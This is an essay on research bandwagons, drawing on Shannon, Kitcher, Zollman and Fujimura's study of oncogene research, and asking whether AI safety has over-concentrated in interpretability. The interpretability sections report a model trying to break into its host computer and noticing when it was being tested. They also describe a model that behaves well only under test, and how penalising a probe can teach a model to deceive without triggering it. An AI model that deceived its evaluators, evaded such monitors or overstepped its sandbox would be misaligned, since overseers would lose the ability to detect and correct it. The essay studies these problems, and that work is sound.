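# Research bandwagons and the concentration of AI safety research in interpretability

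## What a research bandwagon is, and why interpretability raises the question

A research bandwagon is a rapid movement of researchers, money and institutions into one approach, in which each arrival makes the next more likely. Early entrants publish results and write software that later entrants can use, and they eventually join the committees that review and hire newcomers. Scientists have applied the word to their own fields since at least the 1950s, usually as a complaint, and the sociologist Joan Fujimura later used it to describe cancer biologists' turn to oncogenes. AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, may have a bandwagon in interpretability, research that explains a neural network's behaviour by examining its internal workings.

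Whether a bandwagon helps or hurts depends partly on what the rest of the field is doing. A field's research portfolio is the way its people and money are divided among approaches to the same goal. Portfolio risk is the chance that most of the field's effort fails together because it rests on shared assumptions. For example, suppose 100 researchers split evenly among five approaches, each with an independent 30% chance of failing. The chance that three or more approaches fail, and with them most of the field's effort, is about 16%. If 80 of the researchers move into one approach, the chance that most of the effort fails rises to 30%. It is also at least 30% if the researchers stay evenly spread but all five approaches depend on a single assumption that has a 30% chance of being false. So a field can look diverse and still have high portfolio risk. Concentration may be a good choice if the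 favoured approach is much more likely to work than the others, or needs many researchers.

### Growth, share and excess

Complaints about bandwagons tend to conflate a field's growth, one approach's growing share of the field, and growth beyond what the approach's prospects justify. Suppose a field has 100 researchers, 20 of whom work on approach A, and five years later it has 400. If 80 of them work on A, the number working on A has quadrupled but its share is still 20%. A chart of papers on A would rise steeply, but only because the field had grown. If 200 of them work on A, its share has risen from 20% to 50%, but the number working on other approaches has also grown, from 80 to 200.

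A is too big if the next researcher would do more for the field's goal somewhere else, which neither count can show. That takes a judgement about prospects, and such judgements are hard to come by, not least because the people who know A best mostly work on it.

Displacement is just as hard to infer from a headcount. It occurs when one approach grows by drawing people or money that another approach would otherwise have had. In the example, the other approaches gained 120 people, but displacement may still have occurred if some of A's recruits would otherwise have joined them. If A's recruits entered the field only because A attracted them, A displaced nobody.

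### Shannon and "The Bandwagon"

Claude Shannon gave one of the best-known warnings about a scientific bandwagon, which his own work had started. Shannon, a mathematician and engineer at Bell Labs, published "A Mathematical Theory of Communication" in 1948. The theory measures a receiver's uncertainty about which message will arrive. If the possible messages have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the uncertainty in bits is H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ. A fair coin toss carries one bit, and a choice among eight equally likely messages carries three. Shannon also showed that a noisy channel has a capacity, a rate in bits per second below which the right coding can make errors as rare as desired. The theory does not take into account what the messages mean.

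Within a few years psychologists, linguists, economists and biologists were borrowing information theory. The psychologist George Miller, who made serious use of it, wrote of colleagues "making considerable fuss" and using words like "noise" and "channel capacity" in surprising contexts. In December 1953 a *Fortune* feature compared the theory to relativity and quantum mechanics. According to *TMI*, a chapter of the Shannon biography *A Mind at Play*, Shannon had seen a draft and asked for a more modest opening, but the magazine kept the comparison. The chapter adds that invoking information theory was often a shortcut to research funding.

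In 1955 Louis de Rosa, who chaired the Institute of Radio Engineers' group on information theory, asked its members whether they should extend their interests to management, biology, psychology and linguistics. Shannon answered the next year with a one-page editorial, "The Bandwagon". Shannon wrote that information theory had perhaps "ballooned to an importance beyond its actual accomplishments". Its core was a branch of mathematics with a specific purpose, and Shannon argued that applying it to other fields would take slow work with hypotheses and experiments, while some authors had only translated its words. Shannon still expected many of the concepts to prove useful in other fields and thought some early results were promising.

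Shannon was sterner with information theorists themselves. He said they had sold the subject, perhaps oversold it, and should now raise their "critical thresholds" and publish a few first-rate papers instead of many half-finished ones. Otherwise, he warned, the subject's "somewhat artificial prosperity" could collapse overnight, once people saw that a few exciting words did not solve all their problems.

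Two years later, Elias (1958) repeated the complaint in *Two Famous Papers*, which mocked two papers that many authors kept writing under different titles. In the first, "Information Theory, Photosynthesis and Religion", an engineer notices that words like noise, code and receiver can also be applied to psychology (or genetics, or business organization), announces that the discipline at last has a scientific basis, and leaves the details to the psychologists. Elias recommended that this author spend several years working with a competent psychologist. The second paper begins with a radar problem that is interesting only because it is nonlinear. Its author replaces it with an unrelated linear problem that known methods can handle and, after much work, recovers results that others obtained years before. The replacement is a doable problem, meaning one that available tools, skills, funding and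 publication norms allow a researcher to finish, but it is not the problem that needed solving.

*TMI* credits Shannon's editorial and others like it with having had the intended effect. This is doubtful for psychology, because books applying information theory to perception and reaction times kept appearing through the 1960s. Some of that work had looked very good. In one type of experiment, a subject sat before a set of lights and pressed the matching button as each light came on. Reactions took about 0.35 seconds when the lights carried one bit, 0.5 seconds for two bits and 0.65 for three. One would expect this linear increase if the mind were a channel with a fixed rate. Then exceptions turned up. Donald Laming, who had published a book on reaction times along these lines in 1968, eventually concluded that the idea did not work.

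Nelson recounts in *From Efficient Coding to Information Gain* that the applications in psychology dwindled within a couple of decades, partly because psychologists had trouble quantifying how people perceive uncertainty. The mathematics was also a poor match, because Shannon's measure depends only on the probabilities of the alternatives and does not reflect how similar they are. Listeners in a hearing experiment, for example, treat tones of similar loudness differently from tones far apart in loudness. In 1961, John Pierce, an engineer at Bell Labs, had already called much of the literature a "mere association of new terms with old and vague ideas", in a passage that Mind Hacks' *information theory and psychology* (2016) reprints.

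The theory itself was sound, despite the many bad uses people rushed to make of it. Biologists, physicists and statisticians still use it. In 1968 the spacecraft Pioneer 9 carried a digital coding scheme that let engineers on Earth pick up its signal from 40% farther away, and in 1993 French researchers presented codes that came extremely close to Shannon's limit. A bandwagon is therefore weak evidence against the idea at its centre.

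### What interpretability researchers look at

AI safety researchers worry in particular about systems that act against the intentions of the people who build and use them. They work on the problem in several ways:

- Alignment training tries to give a model the aims and habits its developers intend.
- Scalable oversight looks for ways to supervise models on work too hard for people to check unaided.
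- Evaluations test models for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour.
- Robustness research makes models harder to trick into breaking their rules.
- AI control designs monitoring and restrictions that should prevent harm even if a model is trying to cause it.
- Theoretical work seeks a mathematical account of agents, or formal proofs about what a system will do.
- Interpretability examines the inside of the network.

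A neural network is a very large collection of simple units, called neurons, joined by connections. Training adjusts the strengths of these connections, and nobody writes the network's rules by hand. As the network processes a sentence, each neuron takes on a number, called its activation. Anyone running the model can record all of these numbers, but interpreting them is difficult. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of interpretability that tries to reverse-engineer a network's computations into parts a person can understand. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) surveys the field and has contributors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Apollo Research and several universities.

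The early results came from networks that classify images. In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron that detected cars by the wheels underneath them. He reports that language models were much harder to interpret because most of their neurons responded to a jumble of unrelated words and concepts. The usual explanation is that a network uses combinations of neurons to represent more concepts than it has neurons. Astral Codex Ten, a blog that has followed the field for general readers, gives a simplified example in which neurons 1 and 2 firing together might stand for a cat, 1 and 3 for a chair, and 2 and 3 for bread, so neuron 1 on its own has no particular meaning.

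A probe avoids the jumble by looking for one property at a time. It is a simple classifier trained to detect that property from a model's internal activity. To build a probe for lying, a researcher collects activations while the model produces statements known to be true or false, then finds a weighted sum of the activations that is high for the false statements and low for the true ones. The researcher can then compute the same sum on new text. Anthropic used a probe of this kind to check whether its model Claude Mythos Preview registered that it was being tested, and Astral Codex Ten reports that it did so between 8% and 17% of the time. A probe can detect only what somebody thought to look for, and it may miss cases that its training examples don't cover. It also shows little about how the model uses the property.

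A sparse autoencoder (SAE) starts without a list of properties. It is a small network trained to rewrite a model's internal activity as a few active features from a large dictionary. It takes in a list of activations, a, and turns it into a much longer list, f, in which nearly every entry is zero. From f alone it then tries to rebuild the original, producing an approximation â. In a common version, training minimises

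‖a − â‖² + λ‖f‖₁

where the first term is the rebuilding error, the second is the total size of the entries in f, and λ sets how heavily the second counts. The pressure to rebuild accurately from few active entries should, if things go well, leave each entry standing for one concept. Researchers then look at the texts that activate a feature and give it a name. Anthropic found more than 30 million features this way in one mid-sized model, Claude 3 Sonnet, though Amodei thinks that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more.

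Researchers can name a feature without fully understanding what it does. Anthropic used an SAE to investigate cases in which Claude Mythos Preview tried to break into the computer it was running on, and found features for security risks and unsafe code. According to Astral Codex Ten, suppressing these features made the model more aggressive, apparently because it had been using them to recognise actions it should avoid.

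### The hope of catching deception

Two models could behave impeccably in every test even though only one has the aims its developers wanted. The other has different aims but can distinguish a test from real use, and it behaves well only in tests. Their transcripts may be identical, in which case only a difference in their internal computation could tell them apart, and more tests of the same sort would not help. Sharkey and colleagues warn that tests confined to inputs and outputs can miss deception. Amodei compares such tests to asking people whether they are terrorists, where the answers may be informative but are not reliable. His long-run aim is a "brain scan" that would very probably reveal tendencies to lie or seek power, along with many other faults.

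Today's tools may not find the difference inside the second model. Researchers have to train a lie-detecting probe on lies they know about, usually ones they have staged, and the probe may miss lies that arise in other ways. Astral Codex Ten points out that if developers penalise a model during training whenever the probe fires, training can move the concept to a part of the network's activity that the probe does not cover, so that the model keeps deceiving without triggering the probe.

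Interest in the field grew despite these difficulties. According to Astral Codex Ten, the first successes with SAEs in 2023 brought in tens of millions of dollars. In 2025 Amodei wrote that Anthropic was "doubling down", called it an ideal time to join the field, and urged rival companies, academics and neuroscientists to do more. By then some of the early confidence had faded. Different teams had produced different maps of the same model, and the maps generally did no better than simpler methods at practical tasks such as lie detection. Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind has since described its change of course in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

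A bandwagon would produce a breakthrough, an influx of people and money, and then a disappointment, but so would an ordinary young science that tried a promising tool and found its limits. To tell which of these happened, in interpretability or any other field, one has to know whether researchers chose questions because the answers would advance the field's goal or because their tools made the questions doable. One also has to know whether their tests could have exposed a failure, and whether anyone compared the new method with a simpler one. Finally, one has to ask whether rival approaches lost people and money they would otherwise have had, or grew as well.

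## Why researchers crowd into one approach, and when that is efficient

If every scientist in a field works on the approach most likely to succeed, each may have chosen sensibly, but the field would often have a better chance of success if some worked on other approaches. Kitcher (1990) modeled this mathematically in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, and philosophers and economists have argued ever since about the conditions under which it holds.

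Kitcher, a philosopher of science, imagines chemists who want to find the structure of a very important molecule. They can study it with X-rays, or they can guess at the structure and build models from toy parts. They all use X-rays because they agree that this gives each of them a better chance. Unluckily, only model-building could have revealed the structure, so the chemists "are still working on the problem". None of them misread the evidence. But when so many colleagues are already using X-rays, a chemist can do more good by building models, even if X-rays are more likely to work.

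### The best split for the field

Suppose 100 researchers choose between approaches A and B. An approach with n people succeeds with probability q(1 − exp(−n/30)), where q is its chance of success with unlimited people. Let q be 0.5 for A and 0.3 for B, and suppose the approaches succeed or fail independently. Returns diminish quickly, with the first 30 people giving an approach about 63% of its maximum chance of success and the first 60 about 86%.

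If all 100 researchers work on A, the field has a 48% chance of success. If 60 work on A and 40 on B, A has a 43% chance and B a 22% chance, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (0.57 × 0.78), or 56%. The best split, 63/37, is hardly any better. Splitting helps because the researchers who move to B were adding very little to A. The hundredth researcher on A raises the field's chances by about 0.06 percentage points, while the first researcher on B raises them by about 0.5.

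Kitcher used the same kind of curve but assumed, to keep the algebra short, that the two methods cannot both succeed. If p₁ and p₂ are the prospects of the better and the worse method, N is the number of researchers and k measures how quickly a method responds to extra people, the best number to put on the better method is

n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

With the numbers above (k is 1/30), this gives a split of about 58/42. Everyone should work on the better method only if ln p₁ − ln p₂ is at least kN, which here would require A to be about 28 times as promising as B. So with this type of curve, a large field should nearly always divide its people, even when it is clear which approach is better.

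The example makes two generous assumptions, that A and B fail independently and that the researchers know the prospects of each. Suppose first that both approaches rest on one assumption that has a 60% chance of being true. To keep each approach's overall prospects at 0.5 and 0.3, let A's q be 0.83 and B's 0.5 if the assumption is true, and let both fail if it is false. Now suppose instead that the approaches are independent but the field has them the wrong way round, so that A's q is really 0.3 and B's is 0.5. The field's chance of success under each split is then:

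| Researchers on A / B | A and B independent | Both rest on one assumption | Prospects the wrong way round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 / 0 | 48% | 48% | 29% |
| 85 / 15 | 53% | 50% | 42% |
| 70 / 30 | 56% | 50% | 50% |
| 60 / 40 | 56% | 49% | 53% |
| 50 / 50 | 55% | 48% | 55% |

When both approaches depend on the same assumption, the gain from a 60/40 split falls from almost eight percentage points to about one. If that assumption has a 50% chance of being true, A is certain to work whenever the assumption holds and A has enough people. The split then has a 46% chance of success, compared with 48% for putting everyone on A. Splitting is much more useful as insurance against misjudging the approaches. If the field has their prospects backwards, putting everyone on A has a 29% chance of success, and a 60/40 split has a 53% chance.

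### What competition for credit does

Nobody assigns scientists to approaches in these proportions. Kitcher asked what scientists would do if they cared only about winning a prize for the discovery, and if everyone working on a successful method had an equal chance of winning it. A scientist who joined a method could then win only if the method succeeded, and their chance of winning would fall as more people joined.

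In the example, when all 100 researchers work on A, each has about a 0.48% chance of the prize. The first to switch to B would have a 0.98% chance, so researchers move to B until the split is near 70/30, where each one's expected share of the prize is about the same on either approach. The field's chance of success is again about 56%. Researchers acting only in their own interest have come within a fraction of a percentage point of the chance of success under the best split.

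In this calculation, each approach has its own prize. If there is only one prize, and a coin toss awards it when both approaches succeed, joining B is worth less and the split settles near 78/22. The field's chance of success is still about 55%.

Science usually gives credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first, however close the others were. Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, argues that this seemingly harsh rule makes sense as a way to allocate researchers. When a second discovery of the same thing adds little for society, it should also earn little reward, which gives researchers a reason to avoid a programme that already has plenty of people.

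That argument suits a race toward a fixed goal, such as finding the structure of DNA. But Weisberg and Muldoon (2009), in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, point out that in most research, one group's success gives other groups something to build on. They simulated scientists searching a landscape in which each location is an approach to a topic and its height is the importance of what that approach would reveal. Scientists who followed others' discoveries did worse as a group than scientists who ignored everyone. "Mavericks", who avoided approaches that others had already tried, did far better than either, and adding some to a population of followers made the followers more productive. But the simulation leaves out the difficulties of working alone, such as having to build your own tools and find someone willing to fund you.

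Competition for credit can also fail to spread researchers out. Strevens's *Herding and the quest for credit* (2013) examines how the priority rule might produce herding, where one programme has many more researchers than is optimal. If scientists are biased towards a programme, crowding lowers the credit each can expect there, which discourages others from joining. This reduces the excess but does not eliminate it. In the running example, suppose everyone thinks A's q is 0.7 when it is really 0.5. Credit-seekers then settle near 85/15, and the field's true chance of success is 53%, a loss of two or three points. The loss would be much larger if all 100 had gone to A.

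The excess may persist even after researchers recognize the mistake. At 85/15, a researcher who moved from A to B would raise their expected credit by about 40%, so in Kitcher's model people would start to move. But if retraining took a third of their remaining productive time, moving would no longer raise their expected credit, so everyone would stay. Kitcher mentions retraining as an obstacle to moving between whole fields, but the models mostly leave out any retraining needed to change approach.

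Senior researchers may add to the problem by promoting people who share their beliefs. *Beetles* (Akerlof and Michaillat, 2017) models a science in which tenured researchers somewhat favour such candidates, and shows that a false paradigm can then survive indefinitely. Under this kind of favouritism, a young researcher who joins the neglected approach gives up more than the crowding calculation suggests, because most of the people judging the work favour the popular one.

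Funders could try paying researchers to take risks. Weisberg (2013), in *Modeling herding behavior and its risks*, found that such incentives had a small but significant effect on a simulated community's progress, but it is not obvious how funders should set the rewards. Kleinberg and Oren, in *Mechanisms for (Mis)allocating Scientific Credit*, showed that a community can sometimes produce more when certain questions earn more credit than they deserve, so a funder who corrected every apparent unfairness might make the allocation of research effort worse.

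### When early results spread too fast

The argument so far assumes that each researcher knows, or at least has a fixed opinion about, how promising each approach is. In practice, researchers learn this from early results, many of which come from colleagues. Zollman asked in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007) whether a community learns better when everyone sees everyone else's results.

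Suppose four medical researchers can each use an old treatment, which they understand well, or a new one, which is in fact better. They put the probability that the new treatment is better at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. Each works on the treatment they favour, so only the last two test the new one. Both get slightly discouraging results, of a kind that has probability 0.4 if the new treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse. The chance of two such results is 16%. Everyone hears both results and updates by Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds in favour of the new treatment by 0.4/0.6 for each result. Even the most optimistic researcher falls from 0.66 to 0.46, so everyone now works on the old treatment. That work provides no evidence about the new one, so nobody will find out that it is better.

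If the keenest researcher had heard only their own result, they would have ended at about 0.56 and run another trial. Zollman simulated larger groups to see whether this holds more generally. In a ring, each researcher hears only from two neighbours, while in a complete network everyone hears from everyone. Over 10,000 runs at each group size, the ring settled on the better treatment more often but took longer. Unlucky results reached everyone at once in the complete network but only a few people in the ring, where others kept testing the new treatment long enough to correct the mistake. Good results also spread slowly in the ring, which is why it took longer.

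Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, reran Zollman's simulations with a wider range of numbers and found that the benefit of less communication mostly disappeared. In Zollman's version, the old treatment works 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%. With ten researchers, each running 1,000 trials a round, the ring's advantage shrank to less than two percentage points when the new treatment worked 51% of the time, and vanished at 52.5%. More researchers also helped. In a community of 100, with the original 0.1-point difference between treatments, the complete network found the better one in 99.12% of runs and the ring in 100%, but the complete network took 20 rounds on average, compared with 1,977 for the ring.

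Less communication helps when few people are collecting small amounts of data on options that are hard to tell apart. Some young fields may fit this description. Nobody knows which real communities match which settings of the model, so Rosenstock and colleagues are cautious. They conclude that we should worry somewhat less about the effect than Zollman's results suggested. But they never found a setting in which the ring did worse at finding the better treatment.

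They also suggest better remedies than keeping scientists apart. Some researchers can keep testing an option after the first bad results, or the field can demand more data before treating a question as settled. Both remedies keep several options under study for a while and still let everyone see all the evidence. *Better than Best* describes another way to do this, in which members of simulated groups copied any solution better than their own. These groups could outperform groups whose members always copied the best solution available. The benefit comes from delaying agreement, but a community that never agrees can't make use of the right answer even if it has found it.

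### Large fields and slow turnover

Citation records show how real scientists behave, beyond what these models assume. *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (Chu and Evans, 2021) used about 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects to study what happens as a field grows. It found that in years when a field published more papers, its list of most-cited papers changed less and the papers on that list received a larger share of citations. New papers were less likely to become highly cited, and the few that did rose quickly rather than gradually.

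In *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, Chu and Evans compare the ranking of a subject's 50 most-cited papers in one year with the ranking in the next. A correlation of 1 would mean the order had not changed. After they allow for the subject and the calendar year, a tenfold increase in papers published goes with a correlation 0.09 higher, about the same rise as for 15 years of a field's ageing. In electrical and electronic engineering, the largest field in their data, a tenfold increase made a citation by the same author about two percentage points more likely to go to a paper in the top 0.1%. This comparison follows individual authors over time, so the difference cannot be due only to newcomers with narrower reading habits replacing older researchers.

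The proposed explanation is that researchers face too many papers to judge each one on its merits. Physics Today's *It's all too much* (2021) says they instead compare new work with existing paradigms, so a truly novel idea struggles to get noticed. If so, a field could become harder to redirect simply by attracting more people. *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* warns that big fields may be "trapped in existing canon".

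The correlation can't establish that growth stabilizes a field's canon, because a field may instead grow because it has settled on a good set of ideas. Chu and Evans say that they cannot directly rule out the passage of time as a cause of both, though they doubt that any early canon could remain the best basis for exploration for many decades. They also point out that larger size still goes with slower turnover in fields where size and year are not closely correlated, such as biochemistry and molecular biology (0.32).

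Rankings at the top of a big field could also be steadier for a statistical reason, even if nobody's reading habits had changed. Random variation in citation counts is proportionally smaller when the counts are large. If chance alone moves the counts, a paper that averages 25 citations a year will typically vary by about 5, or 20%, while one that averages 2,500 will vary by about 50, or 2%. This effect would not explain why the same authors cite top papers more as their field grows.

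A field can have a stable canon without everyone working on one approach. Rival groups may all cite the same founding papers, and researchers may move quickly between fashionable topics without displacing those papers from the canon. The finding suggests that growth alone does not bring new ideas to prominence, but it does not show whether a particular field has too many people on one approach.

### The case for concentration

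In the worked example, the first person to join an approach was also the most useful. That is often unrealistic. One person with no equipment, software or colleagues may achieve almost nothing, and progress may come quickly only once a group is large enough to divide up the work. Kitcher therefore also considered an S-shaped curve, on which returns start low, rise steeply once an approach has a critical mass of people, and level off when it has all it can use. If an approach can use m people, its chance of success with n of them is

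q(3(n/m)² − 2(n/m)³) for n up to m, and q after that

Suppose A and B, still independent and with q at 0.5 and 0.3, can each use 40 people. A field of 100 can then fully staff both, and a 60/40 split gives it a 65% chance of success, compared with 50% if everyone works on A. If each approach can instead use 100 people, the same split leaves both short of people and gives a 40% chance, while putting everyone on A still gives 50%.

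The S-shaped curve can also keep everyone on one approach. In the earlier case, where each approach can use 40 people, if all 100 start on A, each has a 0.5% chance of the prize. Anyone who moved to B alone would have only a 0.06% chance, so nobody moves, even though filling both approaches would raise the field's chance of success by 15 percentage points. If a laboratory of 20 moved together, each member would have a 0.75% chance. Kitcher concluded that some autocracy can help science, since a laboratory head who takes everyone along can start an approach that no individual could.

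Several ordinary features of research produce these increasing returns. Software or a dataset may take ten person-years to make, however many people use it, so five approaches that each need their own version will take fifty. Results also get checked faster when many groups have the same equipment and skills. One of them can rerun a surprising experiment within weeks, while a team that works alone on an approach may wait years for anyone able to find its mistakes. Students can learn a popular approach from existing courses and code and have a choice of supervisors, and an employer can find several people who already know it.

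These advantages level off as more researchers join. Good software serves the fortieth user about as well as the ninetieth, and a few independent groups may be enough to check most results. The advantages also make an approach easier to work on, but no more likely to reach the field's goal. A student choosing a project will notice that the popular approach offers doable problems, but may never learn that the neglected one would too if someone built the tools.

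Concentrating on an approach that ends in failure may still make sense if the failure shows quickly and people can leave. The original curve illustrates this if n counts person-years of work. One field of 100 people puts everyone on A for a year and, if A has not worked, moves them all to B for a second year. Another field of 100 splits 60/40 between A and B for both years. After the first year, the divided field has a 56% chance of having succeeded, compared with 48% for the first field, but by the end of the second year both have a 63% chance. If the first field instead stays on A for the second year, its chance is 50%.

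## Cancer research turns to oncogenes, 1975 to 1990

To join a research approach, a scientist needs equipment, trained staff, a grant and somewhere to publish, but the models of crowding mostly treat joining as a simple choice. Around 1980, large numbers of American cancer researchers got all these resources and turned to oncogenes, genes that can make a cell cancerous. The sociologist Joan Fujimura, in *The Molecular Biological Bandwagon in Cancer Research* (1988), set out to explain how they did it.

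Fujimura observed university and company laboratories, sat in on tumour biology courses, and interviewed scientists, technicians, students, administrators and biotechnology managers, collecting material until 1986. She also read laboratory manuals and supply catalogues. Her premise was that science is work, and that scientists change their theories partly by reorganizing their daily work. These sources are good evidence of how people joined the bandwagon but weaker evidence of why, since people may later give neater reasons than they had at the time. She had no second field for comparison, and left open whether other bandwagons form the same way.

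### From a chicken virus to human tumours

Cancer is a group of more than a hundred diseases in which cells multiply out of control. Before the mid-1970s, researchers studied it through hormones, chemicals, radiation, the immune system, inbred mice and viruses, but had little success treating it beyond a few leukaemias. Molecular biologists played only a small part. They mostly worked on bacteria and viruses, and nobody could yet isolate and manipulate single genes from human cells. In *How Tumor Virology Evolved into Cancer Biology and Transformed Oncology*, Harold Varmus (2016) recalls that as a medical student he rarely heard the word "cancer" after finishing the pathology course.

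In 1970 Varmus joined a small group in San Francisco starting to study a virus that causes tumours in chickens. One of its genes, src, makes infected cells cancerous, but the virus can multiply without it. Varmus, Michael Bishop and their colleagues wanted to know where src came from. They made radioactive DNA copies of the virus's genes and removed everything that matched a mutant virus lacking src. That left a probe for src, a labelled strand of DNA that sticks to matching DNA. In 1976 they reported that it stuck to the DNA of healthy chickens, and they later found a match in mammals. The virus had evidently picked up a normal animal gene. Biologists call such a gene a proto-oncogene, or an oncogene once a mutation or abnormal activity makes it cause cancer.

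Robert Weinberg and others found similar genes by another method. They put DNA from human tumours into cells in the laboratory and looked for pieces that made the cells cancerous. In the early 1980s they found mutated ras genes, with the same mutations that biologists had already seen in ras genes from viruses. So the people who joined early had evidence to go on as well as fashion.

### The standardized package

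Fujimura argues that cancer research turned to oncogenes quickly because of a "standardized package", her term for a theory combined with techniques that many laboratories can adopt. The theory was that changes to proto-oncogenes might explain many kinds of cancer, whether caused by chemicals, radiation or viruses. The techniques were recombinant DNA methods, which let biologists cut out a gene, join it to bacterial DNA, grow the bacteria to make many copies, and then read the gene's sequence or put it into other cells.

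Biologists first combined the DNA of a bacterium with that of an animal in 1973, and for several years only specialists could use the methods efficiently. By the early 1980s, beginners could do much of the work. Walter Gilbert, who helped invent a way of sequencing DNA, tested it with a student who had never sequenced before, and the student correctly worked out about 1,000 letters of genetic code in seven months. Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory published a manual of step-by-step instructions in 1982. Laboratories could order enzymes by post instead of purifying their own, and companies sold machines that made short pieces of DNA automatically.

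Newcomers could use the techniques to manipulate a gene, but they needed the theory to choose which gene and to interpret the result. Early oncogene researchers used the theory to propose problems that existing laboratories could take on without being rebuilt. For example, one senior scientist had been studying how radiation makes cells cancerous. He sent a student to a nearby laboratory to learn recombinant DNA methods so that the two of them could test whether radiation mutates or moves proto-oncogenes.

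Researchers with different aims could use the package. Tumour virologists, who study cancer-causing viruses, were in trouble. The National Cancer Institute (NCI), the main government funder, had spent almost $1 billion on a programme that assumed viruses cause many human cancers, but the programme had produced little evidence of this in humans. A review committee severely criticized the programme in 1974, and the NCI broke it up in 1980. Proto-oncogenes let virologists study human cancer using many of their existing skills. They also gave molecular biologists entry to a rich field they had barely worked in.

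The NCI needed something to show Congress, and its director, Vincent DeVita, argued that the knowledge gained from the virus programme justified the whole national cancer budget since 1971. He told Fujimura that members of Congress would fall asleep if he explained molecular genetics, so he instead pointed at them and said they had genes that cause cancer.

Oncogene researchers also gave their tools away. One laboratory had a technician making and mailing DNA probes full-time, until it handed its stocks to a non-profit collection that supplied them for little more than the cost of shipping. Anyone could now check results cheaply and test the theory. But a laboratory that received a probe for one suspected cancer gene was likely to study what that gene did, and it had no equally convenient way to study whether the surrounding tissue mattered more. Some recipients were also poorly placed to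 judge what they were adopting. According to one of Fujimura's interviewees, most of the audience at a cell biology conference were awed by a talk promoting oncogenes and could not assess the difficulties in the data.

### Money, jobs and papers

Fujimura's funding figures come mainly from a grants database at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the NCI's parent body. The NIH introduced an oncogene category in 1983, when it counted 54 projects worth $5.5 million. In 1987 it counted 648, worth $103.2 million. Some of this growth may be relabelling, because a virologist who moved from a viral gene to its animal counterpart could have entered the category without receiving any new money. Another category covered cancer research that used genetic manipulation. Its funding was $16.3 million in 1977 and had reached $194.4 million by 1987, about a sixfold increase after inflation.

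These categories had imprecise boundaries. DeVita put the NCI's spending on molecular genetics at $198 million in 1984, more than the database shows for genetic manipulation three years later. Even by his count, molecular genetics took only about a sixth of the institute's $1.2 billion budget. Its share of basic research spending was probably much higher, since the budget also paid for clinical work and education.

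The evidence on jobs and training consists mostly of examples. A molecular biologist appointed to head Memorial Sloan-Kettering, the country's oldest and largest cancer centre, replaced the old leadership with other molecular biologists. Universities, biotechnology firms and drug companies were competing for people with the same training. A postdoctoral researcher told Fujimura that oncogene work would definitely lead to a job in a university or in industry. Students could learn the skills from manuals and courses, or by spending time in a neighbouring laboratory.

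Most oncogene researchers published between two and fifteen papers a year, depending on their seniority, the size of their laboratory and how much they collaborated. The founder of a company that sold oncogene materials counted four or five oncogene articles in *Nature* every week, though he had a commercial reason to exaggerate. Fujimura gives no comparable figures for other cancer researchers, so the size of the publishing advantage is unknown.

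### Which questions gained and which lost

In 1983 a researcher in an oncogene laboratory told Fujimura that his work followed a routine of identifying a protein that helps turn cells cancerous, cloning its gene, and sequencing it. "You can always find money to sequence," he said, though he admitted sequencing might not solve the cancer problem. A graduate student in immunology switched to an oncogene called myc after his professor told him, "There's the funding, go for it." The student reasoned that he could always change later.

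A senior investigator thought this was bad for science. He argued that new assistant professors need preliminary data to win a grant and a grant to keep their jobs, so they avoid difficult fundamental problems and add small pieces to a "well-plowed field". Another interviewee blamed funders for wanting quick results. Either pressure could lead someone to choose an oncogene project even while believing that slower work was more important.

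It is harder to establish what other lines of research lost. *Nature* reported in 1983 that the NCI had cut chemotherapy research by about 30% over six years, and Fujimura cites this as a consequence of the shift to molecular biology. But the cuts began in about 1977, several years before the discovery of mutated ras genes in human tumours, and DeVita said the institute had dropped work it no longer needed, so oncogenes can hardly account for all of the cuts. DeVita conceded that other work would have to go if oncogene research grew, because no budget increase was in prospect. The NCI's budget rose only from $1.2 billion in 1984 to $1.3 billion in 1987, roughly in line with inflation, so some displacement is very likely. Fujimura does not trace which projects ended to make room.

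At Sloan-Kettering, immunology had been the main emphasis, but it lost ground to oncogene research. Tumour virology shrank in a different way, because many of its researchers began studying oncogenes themselves. Varmus recalls that within a few years, researchers in most tumour virology laboratories were more interested in the genes than in the viruses that had led to them.

Fujimura argues that by 1984 researchers were joining oncogene research primarily because it was a bandwagon. Earlier arrivals had created the grants, posts, suppliers and training that made it the sensible career choice, even if it never led to a cure. Her interviews support the claim that careers influenced researchers, but they don't show that careers mattered most. Almost everyone she spoke to was also excited by the science, and one biochemist said the new methods could answer questions that nobody could approach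 any other way. The evidence that oncogenes were important was growing at the same time as the funding, so a scientist who responded only to the evidence might have joined in the same year as one who followed the crowd.

### What became of the promise

Fujimura explains how the bandwagon formed but does not judge whether it was good for cancer research. Her 1996 book *Crafting Science* tells the story at greater length and describes laboratory work closely. Löwy (1998), in *Book Reviews*, admired its treatment of science as work but complained that the clinic is practically absent from a book about cancer and that industry gets little attention. Löwy also doubted that conclusions drawn from a research laboratory would hold in larger settings. *Review of Joan M. Fujimura, Crafting Science* (1999) was much harsher, calling it a "bloodless book" that leaves out patients and takes no moral position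 on how some kinds of cancer research become priorities. These objections do not much weaken Fujimura's explanation of why laboratories joined, but judging whether the bandwagon was worthwhile would require evidence about what happened to patients.

The best result came in chronic myeloid leukaemia, a cancer of the blood. In nearly all cases, part of chromosome 9 has moved to chromosome 22, where a proto-oncogene called ABL fuses with another gene and produces an overactive protein. The drug imatinib blocks that protein. According to *Prognostic scoring systems in chronic myeloid leukaemia*, patients in clinical studies in the 1980s and 1990s had a median survival of about five years. In the main trial of imatinib, about 83% of patients were alive after ten years, as *Four Decades of Molecular Innovation in Chronic Myeloid Leukemia* reports. General improvements in care between the two periods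 are unlikely to explain such a large difference.

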